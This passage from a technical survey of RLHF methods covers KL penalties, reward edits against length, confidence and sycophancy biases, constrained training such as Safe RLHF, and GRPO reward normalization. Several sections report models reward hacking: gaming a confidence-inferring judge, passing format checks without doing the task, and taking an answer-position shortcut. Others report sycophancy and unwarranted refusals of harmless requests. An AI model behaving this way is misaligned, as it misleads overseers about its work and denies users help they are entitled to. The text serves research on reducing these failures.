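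The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model lost. It explained about 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. GRPO kept the model closer to its starting point because it trained the model on its own responses. A simpler method that reinforced only correct samples behaved like GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers written by others behaved like supervised training. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence preserved more of the earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did.

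Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. If the policy can represent any distribution over responses, this closest policy is the starting model restricted to its correct responses. For example, if 30% of a model's responses to a prompt contain lists, but 40% of its correct responses do, the closest policy uses lists 40% of the time. Before training, developers can use this result to calculate a baseline for drift without a KL penalty.

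Real runs may not match that baseline. The theorem models training as repeatedly selecting correct responses and refitting the policy to them, which keeps the ratio between equally correct styles fixed. In Geodesic's toy model, however, ordinary gradient updates increased the share of the more common style. The experiments in "RL's Razor" also relied on benchmark scores, and a model can keep its score on a multiple-choice test while doubling its use of tables. "RL's Razor" is good evidence that skills survive training without a KL penalty, but only indirect evidence about style, tone or confidence.

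### Setting β and choosing a checkpoint

The odds formula gives a first estimate of β. If a property leads by Δ points of reward, holding it to a chosen prevalence requires

β = Δ / log(allowed odds / starting odds)

Keeping the unwanted property in the example from rising above 40% requires a β of about 1.13. At that setting, a desirable property that also starts at 30% but has a two-point lead in reward can still rise to about 72%. The penalty works well when the desirable property has the larger lead. When the unwanted property's lead is as large, no β will limit it without also limiting the desirable one, and the reward needs to change.

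Published runs use far smaller values of β. Lamparth and colleagues set it to 0.02 in the GRPO runs where models became overconfident once the reward included a length penalty. With that β, the formula allows a half-point lead in reward to multiply a property's odds by about 70 billion. GRPO rescales rewards, so this figure does not apply exactly to those runs. But when β is this small, the length of the run and the learning rate probably limit drift more than the penalty does.

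Short trial runs can show whether the penalty is useful. The developer starts several from the same checkpoint with different values of β, including zero, and plots each property against an independent score for the task. If the curves coincide, the penalty is only slowing the run, and choosing an earlier checkpoint would work as well. If a property is lower with the penalty at the same task score, the penalty is worth keeping. Developers can track the KL divergence with or without the penalty because, as Lambert explains, estimating it takes only samples from the policy and their probabilities under the reference model.

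To decide when to stop, the developer needs limits set before the run and at least one measure that does not come from the training reward:

| Curve | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|
| Independent quality score, or audits of accepted answers | It falls or levels off while the training reward rises |
| Properties with a large lead in reward and a middling prevalence | One of them passes its limit |
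| Refusals of harmless requests and sycophancy, on held-out prompts | Either passes its limit, even if the reward never scored it |
| Forward KL and the share of matching responses | They keep rising after the task score has leveled off |
| The highest-scoring 1% of responses | They contain gibberish, empty sections or other exploits |

Early stopping works best on properties that keep growing after the useful gains have ended, as length did under GRPO in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment. It can do little about changes that happen at the start, such as those in the internal features that Soubki and colleagues saw level off within five updates while accuracy was still improving. A property may also rise early in training and fall later, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason to examine intermediate checkpoints. Stopping early would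 then preserve the drift at its worst, so it makes sense to run one trial well past the intended stopping point before fixing the schedule.

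## Changing the reward to remove a bias

A KL penalty limits changes in desirable properties as well as unwanted ones. Editing the reward is more selective in principle, because the developer removes only the part that favors an unwanted property such as length. But the properties of a response are correlated, so an edit aimed at one can change others. Lamparth and colleagues call it bias substitution when an edit shifts optimization pressure onto another unwanted property without improving true quality.

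### Five ways to edit a reward

The simplest edit is a length penalty:

edited reward = r(x, y) − α · L(y)

A length penalty subtracts αL from the reward r, where L is the number of tokens in the response and α is the penalty per token. *ODIN* (2024) reports that this penalty gave higher judge scores at a given response length. Li and colleagues had one of the best results with a relative version, which kept a chat model's answers near their original length and slightly raised its score. Choosing α is difficult because the value that removes the linear relation between reward and length, Cov(r, L) / Var(L), changes as the policy's responses change. A fixed α may therefore be too small early in a run and too large later.

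The main proposal in *ODIN* is a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Their sum has to predict the raters' choices. An additional loss term,

|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L)

is smallest when r_L follows length perfectly and r_Q does not follow it at all. The developer then discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At equal response length, the resulting policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs could also use length penalties and had a larger tuning budget.

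Later attempts to reproduce this were less successful, according to Lamparth and colleagues' survey. Bu and colleagues' version won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%, although its answers were a fifth shorter. Kim and colleagues' version was worse than the model it started from, so their implementation may have been faulty. Bu and colleagues did better when they kept the length output and let the prompt determine its weight. That policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, which makes sense if some questions need long answers.

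Post-hoc calibration removes length bias from reward scores without retraining the reward model. The developer scores a collection of responses, fits a smooth curve of reward against length, and subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from its score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits the curve with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the most weight to responses of similar length. On RewardBench, calibration raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points across 33 reward models. Using calibrated rewards for DPO raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for two Llama configurations and about 7 for two Gemma ones. The method assumes that quality does not depend on length, so it removes part of what the reward should measure when longer answers are better.

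A linear probe edits the reward model's internal activity. *One Bias After Another* takes h, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the reward, for verbose and concise versions of the same correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. The edit removes the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

With α = 1, the edit removes that part completely. In an older reward model, this cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In one reward model, a similar edit for confidence raised the correlation between the model's preferred confidence level and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. At α = 1.5, that correlation dropped to 0.01, so the strength of the edit needs testing.

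The probe did not work for sycophancy. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The edit could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A failed probe is hard to interpret because it can miss a bias when there is too little data or when the model does not represent the bias linearly, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows for demographic bias.

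The fifth approach adds counterfactual pairs to the reward model's training data so that an irrelevant feature no longer predicts which response wins. For example, a developer can lengthen a response without improving it and label the two versions as equally good. Another method, RRM, moves responses between prompts, so that a long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses to a plain answer to the right one. Lamparth and colleagues report that DPO with an RRM reward raised a Gemma model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% and made its answers shorter. Kim and colleagues' counterfactual pairs raised a smaller model's rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. But RRM also lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, similar pairs brought reward models closer to people's judgments overall but further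 from them on lists.

Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* tested several newer reward models trained on data curated to remove the preference for length. On school mathematics problems, these models scored a correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues (May 2026) looked for side effects of a length penalty in the GRPO runs on a small Llama model described earlier. The reward was

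r(x, y) − λ · (tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, with a limit of 256 tokens per response.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
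| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned under pressure | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8 the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Runs without the penalty showed none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

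The proposed mechanism starts from reward models' existing tendency to score hedging lower. At λ = 8, a ten-token phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers the reward by another 0.8 points. Dropping it therefore raises the reward in two ways, and the policy learns to sound certain. The researchers did not test this directly. They measured stated probabilities instead of hedges, and they did not check whether the trained policies' rewards depended more on confidence than before.

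The name "bias substitution" fits only part of the result. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 from falling accuracy and 4 from rising confidence. It remains unexplained why this happened on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones.

The penalty at λ = 8 also overcorrected the drift, leaving responses 22 tokens below their starting length. Without a penalty, they grew by only 12 tokens, partly because of the 256-token limit. At λ = 4, responses returned to roughly their starting length, and the losses were smaller and at or near the limit of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that canceling a length bias does.

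Trivia accuracy at λ = 8 has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a much narrower range, so the four runs must have differed considerably. A developer who did only one run with such a penalty could see a small or very large drop in accuracy.

A 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, suggests that a penalty can shift the optimization pressure to other output properties. Miao and colleagues trained three larger models using PPO and the same form of penalty. The penalized policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem they identified was overcautious refusal. They gave examples of this refusal but did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

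### What a fixed test set cannot show

Developers usually judge an edited reward on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the score uses the true quality of every response in the set.

Their proof uses an example with three properties: length, a second unwanted property, and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the edit removes length. In the audit set the three are uncorrelated, so every audit score is the same in every case. The cases differ only in the reference model. At the KL-regularized optimum, removing the length term changes the average of any property g by

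change = −Cov_ref(g, length) / β

By the covariance rule, removing the reward for length raises confidence if longer responses from the reference model tend to be less confident. The table adapts the example, with confidence as the second property, β = 1, and every variance equal to 1. I reversed the sign of one covariance so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
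|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, with a relocated bias |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by the same amount in all four cases, so checking the target property in the trained policy would not distinguish them either.

The second theorem compares a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the edited reward. It shows that the change in true quality and the changes in the other unwanted properties are together enough to identify the outcome. This is close to a restatement, because the outcomes are defined by these changes, but it is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. The theorem assumes a measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted properties, and developers rarely have either.

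The first theorem proves that audit scores can mislead, but it does not establish how often they do. It also requires that the audit responses come from a source other than the reference model. If a developer scores the reference model's own responses and knows β, the covariance rule can estimate both policies' averages, though it is still unreliable for rare responses. Developers can still get an early warning by checking which properties vary with length among responses to the same prompt.

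The definitions can mislead because they count any change in another unwanted property as redirected pressure, even a decrease. If a length penalty also made a model less flattering, the result would be labeled a contaminated success. A developer should therefore check the direction of each change as well as the label.

### Two published fixes, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc calibration and the linear probe on five reward models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose one response with the edits and one without. The test used 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

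Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, but calibration fits its curve to responses from all prompts together. Suppose one question gets answers of 100 and 200 tokens, both with a reward of 0, and another gets answers of 300 and 400 tokens, both with a reward of 2. Length makes no difference to the reward within either question, but across all four answers, reward rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation between length and reward, but it also gives the shorter answer to each question a 0.8-point lead, a bias that the original reward didn't have.

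Something similar happened in the re-test. The correlations below are average absolute values across the five reward models.

| Measure | Original reward | Calibration | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and reward, all AlpacaEval prompts together | 0.32 | 0.04 | not given |
| Length and reward within AlpacaEval prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Length and reward within GSM8K prompts | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
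| Accuracy of chosen GSM8K answers | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the overall correlation but slightly increased the correlation that affects selection. On AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rates against the original reward rose for two reward models, fell for two, and stayed level for one, with all changes under two percentage points. The clearest harm was on GSM8K, where one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

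The probe had higher win rates than calibration for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, its win rate was 46.2%, lower than any result for calibration. Nearly all of the probe's gain on GSM8K came from the oldest reward model.

Lamparth and Fein, who helped run this comparison, also led the work on the probe. The researchers used one standard calibration setting for all the reward models, although the inventors of calibration made its strength adjustable. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that probes are better in general. The evidence that an overall correlation can hide a bias within prompts is much stronger, because this follows from how the correction works.

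### What thirty papers measured

The same researchers surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other properties were not tracked adequately | 12 |
| No separate measurement of the fix's effect on a policy's quality | 13 |

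Two of the five works in the first row are there because of the re-test. One of them is the probe, although its results were mostly good. Another of the five is a length penalty for DPO, where the win rate on a summarization task fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. The 12 works in the second row may well describe real fixes. Three of them tracked response length in the trained policy, and one of those also tracked refusals. No work in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence.

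One case in the third row resembles substitution inside a reward model. Its developers gave less weight to some preference pairs to make the reward model less dependent on style. In many of those pairs, a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The reward model came to favor short refusals, so its accuracy on an easy test of harmless requests fell by 44 percentage points. Nobody trained a policy on this reward, so its effect on behavior is unknown.

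### How common substitution may be

The evidence for substitution during training comes mainly from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but *BiasReducer* (September 2026) reports a contrary result.

This method edits only the reward model's last layer. It first learns a direction for each of several attributes, including length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it estimates which attributes influence the scores most and corrects up to four of them together. The researchers then trained two policies with GRPO, one of them the same Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues used. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

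| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |
| Qwen, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |

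Verbosity and sycophancy both fell relative to training on the original reward, and quality stayed level or improved. Optimization pressure evidently did not shift from length to sycophancy. But this comparison leaves out stated confidence and factual accuracy, both of which worsened under the length penalty. A judge's overall quality score could fail to reflect such a loss, much as MMLU scores did.

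The two results are compatible because a large fixed penalty can push a policy well past the point where the bias is gone, while *BiasReducer* limits each edit according to how much it reduces accuracy on held-out preferences. Correcting several attributes together may also help. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, which adjusts individual neurons in the reward model, correcting five biases together gave the best balance between two benchmarks. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that most earlier methods handled only one bias or only linear relations. Properties that a joint edit doesn't target can still drift.

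Susceptibility probably also varies between models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which choosing option A was a successful shortcut. On test problems with the options shuffled, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, compared with 67% after ordinary training. Larger models from the same family stayed accurate under the same reward, but size alone did not predict which models would take the shortcut. This suggests that one model's side effects may not appear in another, although the experiment did not involve removing a bias.

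### A checklist for a claimed fix

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for researchers. Adapted for a developer who is deciding whether to trust a fix, they come to eight checks:

1. Compare two trained policies, one with the original reward and one with the edited reward, from the same starting model and with several runs each. Best-of-N is a cheaper first test.
2. Measure quality in more than one way, including open questions with known answers. Any judge model should work from different criteria than the reward does.
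3. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy in both policies, whichever of them the fix targets. Add refusals, hedging, formatting, and anything else that varies with the target property among responses to the same prompt.
4. Check the target bias within prompts. A correlation across all prompts can be zero while the policy still gains reward from the bias.
5. Compare the standard deviation of rewards before and after the edit. If the edit halves every difference in reward, it acts like a doubling of β, and ranking accuracy will not reveal this.
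6. If quality falls, try the edit at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If a weaker version improves quality, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the edit is probably removing something that matters to quality.
7. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family. If the fix was fitted to one kind of preference data, such as ratings by a language model, fit it again to human ratings.
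8. Limit the conclusion to the properties measured. "No substitution among length, confidence and sycophancy" is a claim that evidence can support, while "no substitution" is not.

Few developers will run all eight checks for every change to a reward. The third is a good place to start because it takes little extra work once the two policies exist.

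## Several rewards and hard limits

A developer can also leave the reward model alone, measure an unwanted property separately, and use that measure in training. One option is to subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight w. Another is to keep its average within a limit c:

fixed weight: maximize E[r] − w · E[g] − β · KL

limit: maximize E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[g] ≤ c

Here g is the measure, such as length in tokens or a label that is 1 if a response flatters the user. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty with a fixed weight, and Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards are a sum with many fixed weights. A developer who fixes the weight learns how common the property has become only from the trained policy. If the developer instead sets a limit on how common the property may be, the weight needed to meet that limit is found during training.

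At the KL-regularized optimum, a hard limit and a weighted penalty can give exactly the same policy, because for any limit that leaves the policy some room, there is a penalty weight that exactly meets it. But the right weight depends on the rest of the run. Suppose again that 30% of the reference model's responses have a property, that these earn a reward of 1.0 and the others 0.5, and that β is 0.5. A weight of 0.28 then holds the property to 40% of responses. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps this weight when something else changes.

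| Property's lead in reward | β | Prevalence with a weight of 0.28 | Weight that meets a 40% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 64% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 79% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 0 |

In the last row, the reward no longer favors the property, but the fixed weight still pushes it well below its starting level.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method searches for the right weight as training proceeds. It replaces w with a multiplier, λ, and alternates between two steps:

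1. Update the policy using the reward r − λ · g.
2. Measure the average of g, add α · (average − c) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit, which increases the penalty on the property. It falls when the policy is strictly within the limit, and if it reaches zero, the policy is trained on the original reward alone. The step size α controls how fast the multiplier changes.

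In the example, suppose the limit is 40%, α is 1 and, for simplicity, the policy reaches its new optimum after every change in λ. The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.14, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26, while prevalence falls from 54% to 47%, 43%, 42% and 41%. They settle at 0.28 and 40%. Because the final multiplier is 0.28, loosening the limit by one percentage point would raise the objective by about 0.0028.

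With α = 10, the same procedure never settles. The multiplier jumps to 1.38 and prevalence falls to 7%. The multiplier then drops back to zero, prevalence returns to 54%, and the cycle repeats.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this method to make a chatbot more helpful while limiting harm. Crowdworkers labeled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They also ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

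The limit applied to the average cost. It was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of the multiplier λ, which keeps λ above zero, and divided the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ would not enlarge the updates.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts, and the final model to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of direct comparisons. These gains can't all be due to the multiplier, because each round used new preference data and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

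A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but performed worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier has the same optimum, so the advantage must come from the path that training takes or from gaps between the weights tested.

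Labeling helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the single preferences became much more helpful but improved far less in harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They settled for a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every response meets a limit. But the average can meet the limit even when some responses fail seriously. If 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.8, which meets a limit of 0. For rare but serious behavior, it makes more sense to limit the share of responses above a cost threshold.

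Later work has looked for firmer guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge, and neither needs a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is stricter and requires every policy that runs during training to meet the limits, which matters if real users talk to the intermediate versions.

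### Limits on the rewards themselves

A developer can also limit a reward so that training stops optimizing it once it is no longer a good guide to quality. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality.

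When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate peaks and worked better as targets.

Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both rewards at their proxy points. It let a multiplier become negative, so that training pushed a reward back down if it overshot. The method produced higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten preliminary runs to tune those weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It also held up better when they made training three times as long, because multipliers keep adjusting during training, while fixed weights suit a particular length of run.

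The targets had to be accurate, because setting them 10% too low or too high reduced quality. Moskovitz and colleagues could also search for the targets within a single run, but every version of the method needs some access to true quality. The multipliers were unstable at first, and the researchers had to bound them and make them respond faster. A variant that maximized both rewards while capping each one did worse, probably because its goals conflicted. These results come from a small model and two simple rewards, and no person judged the quality.

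### How GRPO can drown a reward

GRPO usually adds up the rewards before it computes advantages. As *Decomposer* (2026) explains, the component that varies most can then dominate the result, even if the developer gave the others substantial weight. Suppose a reward model's scores range from 0 to 12 and a flattering response loses one point:

| Response | Quality score | Flattery penalty | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
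|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.44 | −2.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.33 | +0.55 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | +0.56 | +1.45 |
| 4 | 12 | −1 | +1.22 | +0.34 |

With summed rewards, training reinforces the flattering fourth response most strongly, and the penalty has little effect. In the last column, each reward is normalized within the group before being added, and the third response has the highest total.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this separate normalization, followed by a rescaling across the whole batch. They also show that summing the rewards before normalizing loses information. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response wins on one reward or both, while GDPO gives an advantage twice as large for winning on both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same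 weighted sum of rewards, however much the individual rewards differ.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When the researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, accuracy was 29.3% but no answer had the correct format. The division may matter here because it enlarges small format differences in groups whose calls are equally good. A developer who removes it to avoid giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions should check that the smaller rewards still have an effect.

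Changing the weights did not reliably control the balance between rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better, as these results on AIME show:

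| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination improved accuracy over the starting model, and it still removed most of the long responses. In a separate experiment on programming, adding a third reward for code that runs without errors made GRPO's responses exceed the length limit more often on three of four benchmarks. The existing components therefore need to be checked again whenever a new one is added.

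Separate normalization has its own problems. If four responses differ in length by only a few tokens, it makes these differences count as much as differences of a thousand tokens. It also leaves correlated rewards free to reinforce each other, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. The covariance of the total advantage with normalized reward k is

Σ w_j · ρ_jk

where w_j is the weight of reward j and ρ_jk is its correlation with reward k. Suppose two helpfulness graders have a correlation of 0.8 and an uncorrelated safety grader has the same weight as each of them. The covariance is then 1.8 for each helpfulness grader and 1 for safety, although all three weights are equal.

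When rewards oppose each other, their sum may hardly vary. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that dividing by the sum's tiny standard deviation can then turn noise into large advantages. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the summed reward but uses a divisor that depends on the correlations between rewards and not on their scales. This prevents a large-scale reward from shrinking the whole update, but that reward still dominates the sum.

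### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

For a yes-or-no property, the covariance rule gives the exact penalty that prevents drift. Shapira and colleagues derived it for sycophancy. Among all policies that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, they looked for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary KL-regularized optimum. The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

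λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(r/β) of agreeing and correcting responses under the reference model. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by m₀/m₁, which makes the two averages equal and removes the drift. The relative probabilities of responses within each group don't change. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty λ is zero and the policy can become less sycophantic.

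In the example of a property at 30% with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, m₁/m₀ is e at β = 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 and prevalence returns to exactly 30%. The penalty equals the difference in average reward here, but not in general. In the earlier example with rare high scores, responses with the property receive 0.2 less reward on average than the others, yet the required penalty is 0.57 at β = 1, 1.36 at β = 0.5, and zero at β = 5. A developer who changes the KL penalty therefore has to recompute the penalty on the property.

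A separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues describe a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. The single penalty keeps average agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They did not test the correction in training and say it "remains theoretical". They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N with a similar penalty in 2024. Nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

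The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply their beliefs without stating them. Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the agreeing responses in the example, or 6% of all responses. With the penalty of 0.5 and β = 0.5, agreement rises to 37%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 93%, because the missed responses keep their full reward advantage. The detector would then flag only 2% of responses, so the penalty would appear in the training log to have worked very well.

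### What Reflection changed in Beam

Reflection used its forecasting rule to choose filters and reward changes against template-heavy answers and unnecessary markdown in Beam. Under this rule, filtering such answers out of the supervised data lowers their starting prevalence, which slows their growth but can't reverse it. Changing the reward can make their advantage negative, so that they decline. Trying another reward function only requires rescoring the same sampled responses. Separately, Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its supervised examples to be shorter and less templated. Scores in its internal chat comparison did not improve at first but rose much faster during later training with the same reward.

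Some tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and during training it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. Reflection added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One checked for unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation, and the other for withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals and requests for clarification in place of an answer. Using both makes it harder for the model to avoid one penalty by making the opposite mistake.

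Reflection multiplied the helpfulness reward by a factor from each grader instead of subtracting fixed amounts. A factor of 0.5, for example, takes 0.4 from a response that earned 0.8 but only 0.05 from one that earned 0.1. The strength of each penalty depended on how often the grader's flags matched human labels. Unnecessary questions became less common. Reflection also used a fixed-weight penalty on the length of the final answer to counter the reward model's preference for longer responses.

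### What limits cost

A policy can game the measure behind a limit as well as a reward. Reflection first rewarded factual answers on five levels, from confident and correct down to confident and wrong. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to three levels (1 for correct, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for wrong) and told the judge to treat a hedged answer as declining. In another task, a program checked whether responses followed instructions about format or wording, and the policy passed the checks without doing what the user had asked. Responses then also had to satisfy a judge that checked whether they addressed the request.

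Properties without a limit can still drift. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a limit on length would not have stopped the models from learning to follow wrong suggestions. Limits can also cause bias substitution, because at any moment the policy trains on r − λ · g, just as it would with a fixed penalty of the same size. But they offer some protection against overcorrection, because the multiplier falls once the policy meets the limit. The strongest length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment pushed responses below their starting length. With a limit set at that length, the penalty would probably have weakened before then.

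Limits can conflict with the reward or with each other. A developer might require the model to refuse at least 99% of harmful requests and at most 1% of harmless ones when no policy that training can reach does both. The multipliers for both limits then keep rising. In Safe RLHF's formula, the reward's weight in the objective is 1/(1 + λ), so a multiplier λ of 99 reduces it to 1%. A multiplier that keeps growing after its property has stopped improving is a warning sign of such a conflict. Bounding the multiplier, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, preserves some weight for the reward, but the policy may never meet the limit.

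### Choosing a method

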